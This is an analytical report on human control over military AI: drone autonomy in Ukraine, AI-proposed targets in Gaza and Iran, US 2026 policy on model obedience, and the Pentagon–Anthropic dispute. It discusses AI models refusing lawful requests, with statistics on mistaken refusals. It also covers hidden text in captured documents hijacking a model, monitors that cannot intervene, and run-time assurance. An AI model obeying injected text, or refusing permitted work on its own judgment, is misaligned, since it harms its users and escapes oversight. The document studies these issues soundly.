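Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, which can cut a drone off from its operator in the last seconds of an attack. One solution is software that finishes the attack without the operator. Suppose an operator selects a military truck, the link fails 500 metres away, and the software keeps steering towards the truck. A civilian car then pulls up beside it, but the operator can no longer order the emergency stop that Russia recommends. The only remaining safeguards are those put in place before launch, such as testing and limits on targets. The outcome would depend largely on how often the software loses its target or switches to another, and Russia's UN papers give no figure for that.

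The other solution is to guide the drone through an optical fibre cable, which jamming does not affect. The operator can watch and abort until the end, which is close to an ideal example of the "timely intervention" on Russia's list. Russia has used these drones since mid-2025, according to the Lieber Institute, and they first struck the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026.

Yet Russian forces have used such drones to deliberately hunt civilians. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, 120 percent more casualties than the year before. The Lieber Institute concludes that Russia's AI-assisted and semi-autonomous weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with the law than to strengthen it. The casualty figures alone don't establish that, because they don't separate drones with AI from drones that people steer by hand, and Russia may have launched many more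 drones in 2025.

The deliberate attacks are stronger evidence against the premise that national enforcement is enough. They are already illegal, and the operators had enough control to avoid them. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would not have prevented them either, unless it also let someone outside the Russian chain of command investigate.

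## Human approval of targets proposed by AI: Israel and the United States

Russia's papers on control deal with weapons that might choose their own targets. Israel in Gaza and the United States in its 2026 war with Iran have instead mainly used AI to propose whom or what to attack. People then approve the proposal, and an ordinary aircraft or missile carries out the strike. Both governments present this human approval as the safeguard, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how well people check the proposals.

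### Why the rules for autonomous weapons do not apply

Suppose software compares phone records with drone footage and flags a house as a probable weapons store. An analyst agrees, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot drops a bomb guided to the house's coordinates. The software picked one house out of thousands, so it may have influenced the outcome more than any of the three people did. But neither the software nor the bomb is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because the software cannot release the bomb and the bomb cannot choose another house. No senior official therefore has to review the software before a unit uses it.

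The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) makes the same distinction. It describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, so software that identifies and selects targets but leaves the attack to a person falls outside the draft. The House version of the next US defence act, which is not yet law, would require guidelines for such software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

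According to CNN, the law of war makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking a target.

### Israel's statements at the UN

In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, a statement to the UN experts, Segev (2019) of the Israeli foreign ministry promised that human judgment would apply throughout a weapon's life, including programming, testing, legal review, approval and the planning of an attack. Where the law requires it, the person using the weapon should also restrict it to a certain area or period.

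An engineer who programs a missile to avoid ambulances may protect more people than an operator with two seconds to react. But the engineer cannot know that families moved into a disused barracks the week before a strike. And if decisions made during development were enough to count as human judgment over a weapon's use, every weapon would qualify, because people developed all of them.

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel argued that international law contains no requirement of "human control". Israel said that control, predictability and reliability may help a force obey the law, but objected to turning them into rules. On this view, an officer who approves a target after ten seconds has not broken any rule about control. A critic would have to show that the officer failed to take feasible precautions in that particular strike, and outsiders rarely have the facts to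 do so.

Israel returned to the subject on 1 September 2026, during the last week of the UN group's work. Under the draft, a weapon did not count as autonomous if people had determined its specific target, and the chair had proposed that they must also have determined "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the essential question is "who determines the target" (United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript). Norway wanted the exclusion to depend on the circumstances of the attack as well. Singapore replied that people can anticipate those circumstances but cannot determine them in advance.

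Israel's argument is reasonable for a missile that needs a few minutes to reach a target its crew has studied. It also depends almost entirely on the act of determining a target, and the Israeli delegate did not explain whether an officer who accepts a software suggestion has determined the target or merely agreed to it.

### The army's account of Habsora and Lavender

The Israel Defense Forces give a more detailed answer in an article on their data systems, IDF (2024), which they published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes four steps:

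1. Software helps an analyst search existing intelligence. Habsora, or Gospel, suggests buildings and other objects that may have links to an armed group. Lavender is a database that connects information about people.
2. A trained analyst examines the suggestion and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target.
3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
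4. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for that particular strike.

The Israeli army says every intelligence officer must follow a standing procedure of its Intelligence Directorate, which does not allow technology to replace people in identifying targets. Neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate it is.

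As described, this is a stronger safeguard than a single approval because the people who identify a target do not also decide to attack it. But the army only summarises the procedure, and does not give a minimum review time, an error rate or the number of suggestions rejected. In March 2026, *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026), written for an Israeli research institute, still urged Israel to help shape governance frameworks and standards for military AI.

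### What journalists reported and the army denies

Investigative reporters described Gospel in December 2023 and Lavender in April 2024, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute. Two claims about Lavender have drawn the most attention:

- *Accuracy*: the magazine +972 reported that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong and that the army considered this tolerable, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*.
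- *Time*: operators reportedly approved each target in about 20 seconds. Wondrasek (2026) repeats the figure in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, without naming the original report.

Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The IDF says the claims that its systems select targets autonomously and that it uses them in breach of international law are "completely false". It says Lavender is not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers may attack. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the NZ Herald, the IDF said its tools had reduced collateral damage, and an intelligence official said an officer must approve every recommendation.

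The report of 20-second reviews describes people approving targets, so it is consistent with the army's statement that people always decide. It is much harder to reconcile with the army's rule that an analyst must thoroughly explore each suggestion. The army could have that rule while some units ignore it, and only records of actual reviews would show whether that happened.

The army's own descriptions have also varied. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* notes that army sources, as well as journalists, described AI as generating targets much faster than analysts could. The army now says that Habsora only suggests where to look. The difference may be partly in terminology, because some officers may use "target" for a suggestion that others would call a lead until someone approves it.

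### How many errors get past the reviewers

Neither side has published a test behind the 10 percent figure, so it serves here only as an assumption. If software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 percent are wrong, the reviewers start with 100 errors among 900 correct nominations. This is the result if they never reject a correct one:

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of all approved targets |
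|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| One fifth | 80 | 8.2% |
| Four fifths | 20 | 2.2% |
| 91 percent | 9 | 1% |

Real reviewers would also reject some correct nominations. If they rejected 5 percent of them, the army would lose 45 valid targets. Such losses give commanders a reason to discourage strict reviews.

Extra reviewers help only if they work independently. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 wrong targets, and the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander each catch half of the errors that reach them. Their reviews would reduce the errors to 50, then 25, then 12 or 13. If the officer and the commander simply trusted the analyst, 50 would remain.

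The number of mistakes also depends on how many targets are nominated. Suppose analysts working by hand find 100 targets and get five wrong. Software with good reviewers, as in the third row, yields 920 targets, of which 20 are wrong. The second method has less than half the error rate but produces four times as many mistaken strikes. The army's claim that its tools make targeting more precise could therefore be true even if the tools have led to more mistakes.

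### Does approval amount to control?

The argument for relying on human approval holds only if the reviewer has enough time, has information that does not come from the machine, can judge it, and is free to refuse.

How long reviewers can spend on each target depends largely on staffing. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. At half an hour per target, the same number would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. RUSI describes the Israeli targeting directorate as having hundreds of soldiers and analysts, so it could probably spend half an hour on each target it prepares in advance, but not on a rocket crew that will drive away in five minutes.

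Independent information is harder to get. The IDF requires an analyst to examine the sources on which a suggestion rests, and to consult additional sources "to the extent" they are relevant. An analyst who rereads the same sources can notice that the software misread a record, but not that the record was wrong. This problem gets worse as an army connects more of its systems. In ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the army's Matzpen technology unit, praised the fact that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now has "the same system with the same data". Sharing data is very useful for coordination, but it leaves the pilot with no separate way to notice headquarters' mistakes.

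A 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, may be an example of people approving a target without knowing a crucial fact about it. The strike reportedly killed about 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* considers AI an unlikely cause. It says people validated the target with satellite images and intelligence reviews, but the intelligence was probably outdated and missed how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard compound. This is a commentator's reading, not a finding of the investigation.

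Reviewers can judge some kinds of proposed target more easily than others. A clear photograph may show an analyst that a supposed missile launcher is a bus. It does not show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so the analyst may have to infer this from his phone contacts, movements and address. A relative or doctor can share many of a fighter's contacts. Analysts also improve at such judgments only if they learn which earlier ones were wrong. RUSI found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender's model during operations, though the IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies its data.

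Of these conditions, outsiders know least about reviewers' freedom to refuse a target. A formal right to reject a target may mean little if a reviewer who uses it has to explain the decision to an impatient superior. The incentives also favor approval, because everyone can see the mistake if a rejected suspect later takes part in an attack, while the unit may never find out that an approved suspect was innocent.

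A low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers approve everything.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting a machine's output too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and the researcher Lauren Kahn looked for both in an experiment with members of the public in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones and could take advice from a human or an AI.

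Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore move soldiers from slight aversion to overreliance. But the participants were civilians who faced no danger and had no superior waiting for an answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often officers would make the same mistake.

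During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing everyone aboard. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had little time and little other information. The US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships, has several levels of automation, and crews train to choose among them as the threat changes. People who compare the two systems often conclude that training and procedures matter as much as the technology.

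Distrusting the machine doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

Some safeguards aim at the bias directly. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert to:

- keep the analyst who finds a target separate from the commander who authorises the attack;
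- hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment;
- require the analyst to give a reason in one sentence.

The second looks the most useful, since an analyst who has already written "probably a school bus" will be harder to sway with a score of 94 percent. It also records how often the score changed analysts' minds. All three take time, which armed forces hope to save by using AI.

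### The revised American targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, its doctrine on how all the services choose and attack targets, but it has not published the text. Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June, citing internal documents. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. Under current practice, a person initiates each action. Under the new doctrine, AI in future systems could start certain steps of the targeting process while a person supervises. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might require the US military to use fully autonomous systems. The Joint Chiefs' spokesperson told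 Bloomberg that the revision followed years of review.

Wondrasek quotes the doctrine as warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and reports that it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas but offers no ethical guidelines. The phrase "initiates actions" could mean that software sends a drone back for a second look at a truck, or that it fires at the truck. The publicly reported lines do not settle which, so they do not support Wondrasek's conclusion that the text ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

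Doctrine is only advice, so it cannot by itself authorise a system to fire at targets it has chosen. Such a system would normally still need senior review under Defense Department Directive 3000.09. A department official also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

The change from approving strikes to supervising them could matter a great deal, because strikes that the reviewer doesn't reach would go ahead instead of being held. Suppose 100 nominations arrive, ten of them wrong, and an overloaded officer has time to examine only 60, including six of the wrong ones. The officer catches about five of those six. If each strike needs approval, about one wrong strike goes ahead. If strikes proceed unless the officer objects, about five do, because the four unexamined errors also go through.

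### Official statements during the Iran campaign

American officials have consistently said that humans, not AI, make the decisions to strike in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to CNN.

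David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. This distinction is clear when software only sorts drone footage, but AI in the Iran war also helped to prioritise targets and build strike packages (the combinations of aircraft and weapons for an attack), according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). A commander who approves the top 50 targets on a ranked list makes 50 decisions, but the software's ranking strongly influences which targets the commander considers.

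Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes. On the first day there were 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also gives the first-day figure of 1,000.

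Many teams work at once, and planners may have studied some targets for years before the war, so reviewers did not necessarily have only 86 seconds per target. An hour of review for each of the first 1,000 targets would have filled 125 eight-hour shifts, which a force of this size could manage in advance. Review is harder for targets that appear after the fighting starts, such as mobile launchers. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many of the strikes were against such targets.

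In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that AI had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that coordinating targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. Stanley does not specify which step now takes seconds. Analysts may have gained time to check targets if it is only the search through sensor data, but they can hardly be doing much checking if the seconds include that work too.

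Stanley describes Maven as a tool that amplifies human judgment, but does not say who approves strikes or how many target nominations people rejected. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Treating the whole chain as one weapon

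CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap between rules for weapons and rules for software by treating the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike as part of the weapon. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a munition or is the software directing one.

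Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande base their argument on Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions. A single small attack drone can require three to six people, so both armies are looking for software that coordinates many drones at once. Once such software can assign a target to whichever drone is nearest, inspecting that drone will show very little about how the target was chosen. Bondar and Mande want American forces to experiment with autonomy now and to do enough evaluation to keep up with the experiments.

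One clear advantage of the proposed definition over the Pentagon's test of intention is that it depends on what the software can do. If an administrator could remove the human approval step by changing a setting, the whole system would count as autonomous, even if nobody planned to do so.

It would not obviously cover the systems used in Gaza, however, because software that can only recommend a target cannot engage it. CSIS also writes that the directive would then apply to any AI agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, which is much broader. That might include a program that translates intercepted calls or routes fuel trucks. Three senior officials could hardly review every such program, let alone repeat the review whenever a supplier changes the model.

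A narrower version would cover any software that nominates or ranks targets, and would require testing it together with the people who use it. Testers could enter known false targets at the start of the chain, such as a clinic with an old military address, and count how many reach a pilot as approved strikes. This would give a combined error rate for the software and its reviewers. Neither the Israeli army nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a rate.

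## Whose instructions a general-purpose AI model must follow

Unlike targeting software, which produces a suggestion whenever someone runs it, a general-purpose model may refuse some requests because its developers trained it to. The company that sells it may also forbid certain uses in the contract. The US government has therefore had to decide whether such a model should follow its user, the military hierarchy, the law or the supplier. It answered in two 2026 documents, which are probably the closest thing to an alignment requirement in published military policy.

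### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Most of it concerns speed. It sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their release, which buyers must treat as a "primary procurement criterion". Many staff use the models through GenAI.mil, which Hegseth plans to extend to all classification levels.

Hegseth also wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had until 8 July to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The Pentagon was already demanding such terms in autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

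A lawful use of AI can still break the Pentagon's own rules. For example, if the Army wanted a language model to choose targets for a drone, Directive 3000.09 would normally require senior officials to approve the weapon. But the Pentagon can waive or rewrite the directive because it is department policy. If it did, a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would have no contractual ground to object. The department's lawyers would also be the first to decide whether a use is lawful.

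The clause does not change the model either. A supplier could sign it and still deliver a model that refuses to plan an air strike, because the refusal comes from training.

Hegseth's remark that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is ambiguous. AI researchers would probably take "alignment" to mean the match between a model's goals and people's intentions. But Hegseth does not define the word and uses it in a passage about adoption rates, so he may only mean agreement among the department's offices. If he does mean AI alignment, the comparison is too general to guide a buyer. A model that formats memos badly and a model that conceals its mistakes are both imperfectly aligned, but a sensible buyer would tolerate only the first.

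### Benchmarks for "model objectivity"

The department's AI chief had until 9 April 2026 to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become another primary criterion for buying models. It is unclear whether the benchmarks were established on time. The memorandum defines objectivity only by contrast with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

A benchmark could use questions with known answers, such as a missile's range, and count the errors. It could also use the sycophancy test, which attaches opposite political opinions to the same question. Neither method works well for a question like whether a foreign government will survive the year. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the score would mostly measure whether the model's answers match the opinions of the people who wrote the test.

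Objectivity can also conflict with obedience. If a commander asks for a report that a brigade is ready for combat when half its vehicles are broken, an objective model should point out the broken vehicles. But an officer may lawfully want fake radio messages to mislead an enemy, and a model that never wrote anything false would be useless for this. A good benchmark would have to distinguish misleading the user from helping the user mislead someone else.

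### Steerability and controllability

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Controllability means being able to monitor and correct the system.

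A system can be steerable without being controllable, and vice versa. If engineers train a model to prefer routes that save fuel, then install it on a remote vehicle that nobody monitors, the model is steerable but not controllable. A model that keeps flattering officers however its developers retrain it is not very steerable, but supervisors can still control it if they read its answers and withdraw it when necessary.

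A model can be steerable without being aligned, because the definition of steerability does not specify whose objectives count. Someone who steals a copy of a highly steerable model can retrain it for their own purposes. Attempts to shape a model's behavior can also have unintended results, such as sycophancy.

NSPM-11 makes research on both properties a priority but contains no test for either. It also orders a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance by 3 October. In its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects this requirement to affect how agencies buy AI. The White House wants the strategy to set baseline security practices that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, a narrower scope than the strategy's title suggests. A model could be protected in all three ways and still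 follow the wrong person's instructions.

It is unclear whether the agencies finished the strategy on time. They had to submit it to White House officials for review before publication, so a completed version may not be public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, due by early September, that could contain stricter rules.

### What suppliers may not be able to do

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

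Taken literally, this bans the *capability*. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, whatever it has promised. Only running a copy on computers the company cannot reach would remove the capability. But the White House allows agencies to meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", so it may accept a promise in some cases.

Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. A single disagreement over contract terms would not obviously count as a repeated pattern. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as an operational need or a test, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

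The memorandum leaves open whether a refusal built in during training counts as a capability to "prevent use". The company no longer controls the model after delivery, but its training choices still stop the user from doing some things. If such refusals count, almost every commercial language model would violate the rule to some degree.

### The user, the chain of command and the law

"The model must obey" can mean that it obeys whoever is using it, or that it obeys the lawful chain of command. A separate requirement is that it refuse unlawful orders. These requirements give different results in fairly ordinary situations:

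| Situation | Obey the user | Obey the lawful chain of command | Refuse unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner with proper orders asks how to destroy a bridge | Help | Help | Does not apply |
| An analyst with a valid account asks for a journalist's movements, without legal authority | Help | Do not help | Refuse |
| A clerk tells the model to change a supply plan that only a colonel may change | Change it | Keep the colonel's plan | Does not apply, unless the change is itself unlawful |
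| Hidden text in a captured document tells the model to delete files | Ignore the text | Ignore the text | Does not apply |

The January memorandum comes closest to requiring that a model obey its user, since it calls for truthful responses "to user prompts" and removes suppliers' limits on lawful use. NSPM-11 is closer to requiring that a model obey the chain of command. It calls for the updated Directive 3000.09 to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as the line of designated individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

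That definition excludes the analyst's request, because tracking a journalist without authority is not a lawful objective. It also raises a question about the AI agents the Pentagon is developing for planning and battle management, because an agent that receives a task from another agent is taking an instruction from software, not from an individual in the chain of command. Someone would have to be able to trace the task back to a person with the authority to order it.

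#### A lawful request that the model declines

A civilian agency has already had a case similar to the planner's. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which refused some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent.

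Such refusals make more sense for public users, because a commercial model usually lacks the information to distinguish an epidemiologist asking how a virus spreads from someone planning an attack. A separate government version largely solves this problem, but it also gives a more permissive model to any employee who wants to misuse it.

#### An unlawful order from an authorised user

NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance and requires AI to operate lawfully, but it does not explicitly require a model to refuse the analyst or report the request. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for preventing such abuse. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

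There are practical reasons not to rely on the model to refuse unlawful requests. Whether a strike is lawful may depend on intelligence that the model has never seen, and the user can lie to it. Mistaken refusals could also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose staff send a model a million requests, 100 of them unlawful, and it refuses 90 of the unlawful requests and 1 percent of the lawful ones. It would then refuse about 10,000 lawful requests, and fewer than one in 100 of its refusals would be correct.

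The argument for having a model refuse some requests is that AI reduces the number of people who have to cooperate in an abuse. Illegally following 10,000 citizens used to take many analysts, any of whom could object or inform Congress. If a model does their work and never refuses, one analyst may be enough. As a reasonable compromise, the model could refuse flagrant cases and, in doubtful ones, ask the user to enter the legal authority for the request. A dishonest analyst could invent an authority, but would leave a record for an auditor.

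#### A supplier's safety update during a war

Suppose a supplier discovers during a war that hidden text in captured documents can take control of its model, and trains a corrected version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude models cannot be updated like conventional software, so a new model has to replace the old one completely. The replacement may therefore fix the weakness but translate less accurately, or refuse requests that the old model accepted.

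Under NSPM-11, the supplier needs approval before making the change. This protects troops from suddenly losing a function, but they keep a model with a known weakness until somebody approves the new one. Testers could shorten the wait by keeping a fixed set of lawful military requests, running it on both versions and examining every answer that changes from help to refusal. They would still miss changed answers to requests that nobody had thought to include.

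### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

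The dispute became public early in 2026:

- *24 February*: Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the department would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
- *26 February*: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.
- *27 February*: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
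- *3 March*: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- *9 March*: Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April the Congressional Research Service noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading model in autonomous weapons, so part of the dispute was about future use.

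Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo published by a news site, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that agreement as "safety theater". The layer's value would depend on who operates it and what it can do. If OpenAI could use it to block lawful requests, it would be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11. If it only kept records, it might help an investigator but would not block any requests.

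The government version of Claude has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which were only contractual.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

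### Two courts, two laws

The courts have reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Washington ruling.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
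| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes. Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | No. Good intentions make no difference |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. It also retreated from its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. The evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it. The government then argued that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers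 could do the same, and that the Pentagon can test each new model before using it.

The majority in Washington gave more weight to future versions. It accepted that Anthropic may have no hidden switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new model through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The 30-day target increases this dependence, because each time the department replaces a model, it relies on choices that a supplier has just made. The January memorandum partly remedies this by requiring modular systems in which the department can swap one supplier's component for another's.

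The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer of a language model shapes its behavior through training, and most train it to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

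The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun deploying leading models tuned for military use.

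### Should the government or the supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can stop an illegal programme, but the public cannot vote out a software company's chief executive. A missile manufacturer does not choose the missiles' targets. If five AI suppliers each prohibited different lawful uses, officers would have to check five sets of terms before making a plan, and a company could change its terms under new leaders.

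Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar point about the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, for example, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions, which an officer under missile attack would not have time to do.

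Anthropic does not dispute that the government makes military decisions, but it argues that it knows where its models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Similarly, a crane manufacturer knows better than most customers how much its crane can lift. A supplier that says its model is not ready to select targets also provides the kind of information the Pentagon's own principle of well-defined uses calls for.

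This argument supports a warning more clearly than a ban. The Pentagon could run its own tests and decide that the model is good enough. It may also know things that Anthropic does not, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude. The argument gets weaker as models become more reliable. Amodei has also said that autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for national defence.

The restriction on surveillance instead reflects Anthropic's belief that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, a model might combine millions of scattered records, each lawfully obtained, into detailed profiles of ordinary people. A more accurate model would increase this concern. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that Congress should fix the law, but until Congress does, an "any lawful use" standard would permit this surveillance.

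For limits based on reliability, the contract could require the supplier to disclose its test results and list the uses for which it considers the model unready. A named official would then have to accept the risk in writing before the government used the model for any of them, much as the US military safety standard requires when a programme skips part of its software analysis. The government would still make the decision, but would find it harder to ignore what the supplier knows.

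It would not satisfy a company that objects to a use on principle. Such a company can decline to sell, and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. Both courts accept that the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude. But if the Washington ruling stands, a company that already supplies the military and openly insists on a limit may also risk a national security label.

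## Verification methods developed for military AI

Engineers need evidence that a military AI system will stay within its limits, whoever sets them. This evidence is hard to get from testing alone when the software is learned, especially if suppliers replace their models often. One approach is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, verified system can overrule the unverified AI during use.

### How run-time assurance works

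Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual arrangement. It has an untrusted controller (a neural network, for example, or a human pilot), a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. In an aircraft, they repeat the same steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "push the nose down".
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed the command.
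3. The monitor then predicts what would happen if the backup took over from there.
4. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes control.
5. The backup flies until a release condition holds, for instance that the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground. Some designs wait for a person to hand control back.

The third step is necessary because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the last point where the backup still works.

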